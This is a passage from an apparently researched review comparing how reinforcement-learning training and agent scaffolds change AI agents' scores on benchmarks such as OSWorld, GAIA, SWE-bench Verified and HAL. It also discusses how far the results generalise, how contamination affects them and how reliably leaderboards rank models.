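Two direct tests used benchmarks outside the main six. In one, Yu and colleagues trained a model in a light scaffold called ZeroClaw, using supervised fine-tuning and then RL, and tested it on everyday tasks such as handling email. It gained 13.5 points in ZeroClaw, but only 3.3 in OpenClaw and 4.6 in Codex, neither of which was used in training. A model trained in all three gained 16.0 points in ZeroClaw, 9.5 in OpenClaw and 20.3 in Codex.

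Bai and colleagues found that more of the gain carried over, though their scaffolds were more alike. They made 243 versions of one scaffold by changing its system prompt, tool names, tool output, memory handling and work procedure. After RL in a single version, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 59.8% in that version and averaged 48.1% in 18 unfamiliar ones, up from 34.8% before training. RL across 18 other versions raised the average in the unfamiliar ones to 58.6%, while the score in the original version stayed almost the same (59.6%).

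However, gains do not always carry over. Bai and colleagues trained a 4B model in a single version, and its score in Claude Code on a harder benchmark of professional tasks fell from 6.8% before training to 5.8% after.

### Other explanations for the gains

Training can raise a model's score partly by teaching it to use the tools. Qwen3.5-4B gained 22.6 points in Codex, whose commands were unfamiliar to it, and 0.6 points in Qwen Code. Learning the tools probably explains much of the Codex gain, and Xu and colleagues give the same explanation.

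Learning the tool format can't account for much of the gain in LEGO-RL's OpenHands SDK run, because only 1.07% of the model's tool calls were malformed at the start. It also can't explain the small OpenHands gain in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, because that training involved no tools.

The training tasks may also resemble the test tasks. This is a serious problem for WebAgent-R1, which used the 647 WebArena tasks outside its test set for RL. Those tasks involve the same websites and come from the same templates as the test tasks, so many test tasks probably differ from a training task only in a name or a number. The problem is much smaller for LEGO-RL because its training and test tasks come from different projects.

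Gains on training tasks can overstate gains on the benchmark. When Xu and colleagues trained a model in Claude Code, its success rate on training tasks rose from 28.8% in the first ten steps to 67.0% in the last ten, while its score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 4.8 points. The model went through the training set only once, so it was not simply remembering answers.

Supervised fine-tuning before RL makes it harder to tell what RL added, but Lai et al., Yu et al. and Wei et al. all report a score between the two stages. LEGO-RL and *Polar* avoid the problem by applying RL directly to the released models. However, LEGO-RL's starting model already scores 64% on SWE-bench Verified, so it has presumably had a lot of agent training. LEGO-RL therefore measures the effect of more training rather than the full difference between a chat model and a trained agent.

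None of the studies shows whether the gains would be similar for much larger models. The starting models had between 3 and 35 billion parameters, and the ones behind OpenAI's agents are probably far larger. Bai and colleagues found that RL in a single scaffold raised the average score across their tests by about 8 points for a 4B model and 6 for a 30B model, but two sizes are too few to show a trend.

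None of these teams appears to have put as much effort into tuning a scaffold for the untrained model as they put into training. Nguyen and colleagues came closest, by fitting the scaffold to each family of models. Wei and colleagues tried two prompts. Asking the model to think before each action raised the untrained 3B model's score from 3.2% to 6.1%, and that of OpenAI's o4-mini from 15.9% to 36.9%. Lai and colleagues let GPT-4o call functions inside applications as well as click and type, which raised its OSWorld score from 11.2% to 26.2%. That 15-point gain is about as large as their gain from RL, which they measured on a different model.

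Experiments that keep the scaffold fixed can miss a larger gain from changing it. In *Polar*, RL raised Qwen3.5-4B's score in Codex from 3.8% to 26.4%, a gain of 22.6 points. Switching the untrained model from Codex to Qwen Code raised its score to 34.6%, a gain of 30.8 points. Training still helped in Pi, a scaffold that already suited the model, where it raised the score from 34.2% to 40.4%, the highest score in any of the four scaffolds.

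## Experiments that change the scaffold and keep the model fixed

To measure a scaffold effect, a tester runs one model in two scaffolds and subtracts the scores, s(M, H₁) − s(M, H₀). This doesn't require access to the model's weights, so outsiders can do it with large commercial models that they can't train. The effects they have found range from almost nothing to more than 30 points.

### OSWorld-Verified

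In July 2025, OSWorld's maintainers fixed about 300 reported problems and re-ran the leading agents themselves. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) lists problems such as websites that had begun to block agents and checks that rejected correct results. The maintainers mostly repaired the checks and changed instructions only where they had to.

They ran OpenAI's o3 both alone, in a plain loop of screenshots and clicks, and inside several scaffolds. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the official results, gives these success rates by step budget:

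| | 15 steps (%) | 50 steps (%) | 100 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 9.1 | 17.2 | 23.0 |
| o3 in Jedi | 42.4 | 50.6 | 51.0 |
| o3 in GTA1 | – | 48.6 | 53.1 |
| o3 in Agent S2.5 | 39.0 | 54.2 | 56.0 |
| OpenAI's trained computer-use model | 26.0 | 31.3 | 30.5 |

At 100 steps, Agent S2.5 raised o3's score by 33 points, which put o3 more than 25 points ahead of OpenAI's trained model. The trained model scored below the 38.1% that OpenAI had announced. XLANG Lab wrote its own code to run the trained model, which may explain part of the difference.

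Without a scaffold, o3 scored below the trained model at every budget. XLANG Lab mentions a score of about 5% for GPT-4o, the model behind OpenAI's agent. This is the closest substitute for the GPT-4o run that OpenAI left out of its launch, and it suggests that training added roughly 25 points. The estimate is rough because the 5% was reported without a step budget and may not be from the same re-run.

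Some of the scaffold effect comes from training a second model that is part of the scaffold. According to the *OSWorld* site, many scaffolds pair a general model that plans with a specialised grounder that finds the right place on the screen. In the Jedi entry, o3 decides what to click and a 7-billion-parameter grounder supplies the coordinates. With 15 steps, the pair scored almost twice as high as o3 alone did with 100.

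Many scaffolds also let the model run code. GTA1 had this option in the official results, but Jedi and Agent S2.5 did not, so o3's large gains didn't depend on running code. CoACT-1, the best scaffold in the July 2025 results, used code and scored 59.9% at 100 steps, 16 points above Claude 4 Sonnet, the best model running alone.

By August 2026, the best scaffold's lead had shrunk to about four points. Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% alone, and the top scaffold, from the company Intelligence Indeed, scored 90.2%. This gap can't be attributed to the scaffold alone, because the official results don't list the model inside it, and because it could run code while Fable 5 could not.

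The same model's score still varies considerably between scaffolds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% alone and 81.5% in Pointer Agent, which adds code execution. Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 66.0% and 76.3% in four scaffolds that each made one attempt of up to 100 steps.

The lead may have shrunk for several reasons. A model that already scores 86%, well above the human score, leaves a scaffold little room to improve. Recent general models have also been trained for agent work, so a model running alone in 2026 is not the same kind of chat model as GPT-4o. The tasks also changed somewhat between the two dates.

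### GAIA

Starace designed a more controlled comparison and registered its predictions before collecting data. Five models each ran in three scaffolds on the validation questions at Levels 1 and 2, with three attempts per question. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished. A fault involving Anthropic's web-fetching tool caused 314 of the 348 failures, all of them with Claude models in the two scaffolds that plan first.

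The table shows the gap between each model's best and worst scaffold, in percentage points. Starace calculated it twice, counting the runs lost to the fault as wrong answers and then leaving them out:

| Model | Level 1, fault counted as wrong | Level 1, fault left out | Level 2, fault counted as wrong | Level 2, fault left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23 | 25 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 13 | 10 | 22 |
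| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13 | 3 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The 28-point gap for Opus 4.7 is based on the assumption that the lost runs would have succeeded about as often as the others. If all the lost runs would have failed, the gap is 14 points. The gaps of 4 and 6 points for GPT-5.5 could be due to chance. No two scaffolds differed clearly for that model, and random variation alone would produce some gap between the best and worst scores.

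Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. Among the Claude models, this was true at Level 1 once the faulty runs were left out, with gaps of 25, 13 and 3 points from weakest to strongest. It was wrong at Level 2, where Opus had the largest gap, possibly because Opus already got 83% of Level 1 right in the basic scaffold and had more room to improve on the harder questions.

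The basic scaffold, ReAct, had a full web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. With the faulty runs left out, Opus's Level 2 scores on those other two scaffolds differed by only about 1 point. Most of Opus's 28-point gap therefore can't be credited to how the scaffold organised the work, since the tools changed as well.

For other models, the organisation clearly mattered. With identical tools at Level 2, Gemini did 11 points better when it wrote a complete plan first than when a planner, an actor and a rater shared the work. Haiku did at least 20 points worse with the complete plan, so a designer who tested only one of these models would have picked the wrong scaffold for the other.

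Starace turned off the models' extended reasoning to save money. A scaffold that makes a model write a plan may partly replace that reasoning, so the gaps between scaffolds could be smaller in normal use. The answers to the validation questions are public, and one scaffold's search tool may find them more easily than another's browser. The study did not include Level 3, which has the longest tasks.

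### BrowseComp-Plus

Results on the live web change from day to day, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of a better search tool. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) solves this by giving every agent the same fixed collection of documents. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly when it searched with BM25, a standard keyword-matching method. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which matches text by meaning, it answered 70.1% correctly and needed fewer searches.

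The 14-point gain came entirely from outside GPT-5. But the better retriever is a trained model, much like the grounders on OSWorld, so this scaffold effect also depends on training a model other than GPT-5.

### SWE-bench Verified

Early scores on SWE-bench Verified depended heavily on how much work went into the scaffold. Pimpale and colleagues (2025), whose figures Starace cites, reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% with little effort to bring out its best performance and 62.2% with a lot.

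Brand and Denain collected similar comparisons in mid-2025. A custom scaffold raised Claude 3.7's score from 62.3% to 70.2%. GPT-4o scored 23% in SWE-agent and 33.2% in Agentless, which follows a fixed workflow. DeepSeek's updated R1 scored 33% in Epoch AI's setup, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with Agentless. For newer models, Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports differences of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking.

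Independent scores can therefore be well below a developer's own. The gu-log blog post *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* reports second-hand that GPT-5.1 scored 68% in Epoch AI's scaffold, compared with the 76.3% OpenAI reported. The post attributes the whole gap to the scaffold. Epoch AI also leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its machines, but it calculates that this could change a score by at most 3.2 points.

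Epoch AI replaced its scaffold in February 2026. According to its page on SWE-bench Verified, scores then rose significantly. The new scaffold is still a simple loop, with a command line and two editing tools in the formats that Anthropic and OpenAI use. Epoch AI changed the test environments and token limits at the same time, so the better tools may not account for the whole increase.

Another solution is SWE-bench's "bash only" leaderboard, which runs every model in the same scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, and gives it only a command line. SWE-bench's maintainers re-ran the current models this way in February 2026. Willison's *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (2026) welcomed the results because the labs had not produced them. By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.0% in mini-SWE-agent, according to the SWE-bench Verified page of Vals AI, a testing company. A more elaborate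 scaffold could therefore add at most three points.

There are good reasons to distrust high scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI stopped reporting them in February 2026, and *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why. Engineers had reviewed 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function name that wasn't in the issue report, and others checked for features that weren't specified there.

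OpenAI also found contamination. It had GPT-5 question three models from different companies for 15 turns per task, and each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of some tasks. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required and that appeared in the project's later release notes.

The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark (82 of 500). A model scoring 97% fails only 15 tasks, so it must pass most of the flawed ones. It may have guessed what the tests required, or the tests may have been easier to pass than the reviewers thought, but memory of the original fixes is probably part of the explanation.

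OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with less contamination. The scaffold can affect scores on it too, at least in some comparisons. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites scores of 45.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in the benchmark's standard scaffold and 55.4% for the same model in Claude Code.

A test on a revised version of the benchmark found much smaller effects. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports results on 642 tasks for three open models, each run in mini-SWE-agent and two scaffolds with more tools. The choice of model explained 2.7% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, about nine times the 0.3% explained by the choice of scaffold. Both shares look small because each run either passes or fails. If half the runs have a 45% chance of success and the other half have a 55% chance, that ten-point difference explains only 1% of the variance.

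The scaffold affected token use more than accuracy. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another. Inkling was the only model whose accuracy changed much. It scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one scaffold than in the other two.

### Comparisons across benchmarks

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) records the accuracy and cost of many models on nine agent benchmarks, including GAIA and a 50-task sample of SWE-bench Verified. Each benchmark has two or three scaffolds, usually one built for that benchmark and a general one in which the model acts by writing Python.

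Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, in *Just a Wrapper?* (2026), used HAL to compare how much models and scaffolds matter. The benchmark and the cost of the run together explained about 52% of the variation in scores. Adding the identity of the scaffold explained more of the remaining variation than adding the identity of the model. In some cases, a different scaffold gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost.

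Better models tend to cost more, so an analysis that holds cost fixed removes part of the difference between models and does not show that scaffolds affect accuracy more than models do. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that their results depend on the general scaffold they used as a baseline, and that the benchmark-specific scaffolds may fit their benchmarks too closely. Most of those scaffolds were used on only one benchmark, so their effects are hard to separate from that benchmark's difficulty.

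Changing the scaffold also changed how the models ranked on some benchmarks. On GAIA, two models picked at random kept the same order in both scaffolds only 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two rankings were unrelated. On CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce scientific results, the models that did best in one scaffold tended to do worse in Claude Code. Rankings on the scientific programming benchmark SciCode stayed mostly the same.

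*Efficient benchmarking of AI agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) seems to contradict this. It covered 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations on eight benchmarks. According to Starace's summary, changing the scaffold made exact scores harder to predict, but the rank order remained stable.

The two studies probably rank different things. A leaderboard can rank complete agents, each a model in a particular scaffold, or the models themselves. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) measured how well HAL does each, on a scale from 0, where a ranking reflects no lasting differences, to 1, where it reflects only lasting differences. Rankings of complete agents scored between 0.935 and 0.994, depending on the benchmark, while rankings of models scored between 0.148 and 0.841. The order of agents can therefore be stable even if the order of models changes with the scaffold.

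Their formula for the reliability of a model ranking shows why:

reliability = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × task)/t + V(model × scaffold)/h + V(residual)/(t·h)]

Each V is a variance, t is the number of tasks and h is the number of scaffolds. The formula leaves out any effect a scaffold has equally on every model, because that doesn't change their order. V(model × scaffold) is the variance from the interaction between model and scaffold, and only testing more scaffolds reduces its effect. With HAL's two or three scaffolds per benchmark, Hardy and colleagues calculate that even an infinite number of tasks would raise reliability by less than 0.1.

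Scaffolds also seem to matter less when nobody has tailored them to the benchmark. Bandel and colleagues tested five scaffolds with five models on six benchmarks, without adapting the scaffolds to each benchmark. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), which summarises the study, reports that among the commercial models, the model explained more of the variation than the scaffold did. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* also used general coding scaffolds, whereas most of the alternatives in HAL were built for a single benchmark. This difference in scaffold design could explain much of the disagreement with Gundlach and colleagues.

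### Will scaffolds remain important?

Gundlach and colleagues expect scaffolds to remain at least as important as they are now. They think it less likely that stronger models will stop needing elaborate scaffolds, for example by building tools as they need them. They also speculate that scaffolds could concentrate the AI industry in fewer companies, partly because a company can develop a model and a scaffold together. For example, Anthropic can train Claude inside Claude Code and then adjust Claude Code to suit Claude, which outside developers can't easily copy. LEGO-RL's gains varied with the scaffold used in training, which is consistent with a benefit from joint development. The unusually high scores of Claude models in Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard are also consistent with such a benefit, although Gundlach and colleagues say that their data can't show that joint development caused them.

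Josh Tobin, one of the researchers behind Deep Research, argued instead in the OpenAI team's interview with Sequoia Capital that people keep trying to write procedures smarter than a model's own approach, but models usually find better solutions as the field advances. If he is right, a model with a few general tools and enough RL can learn to plan, check its work and try again without a scaffold that prescribes those steps.

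The shrinking lead of scaffolds on OSWorld supports Tobin's view. The high scores in mini-SWE-agent do too, though contamination makes them weaker evidence. But Pointer Agent raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by nine points, which is evidence that scaffolds still help recent models. HAL has too few results over time to show whether scaffold effects are growing or shrinking.
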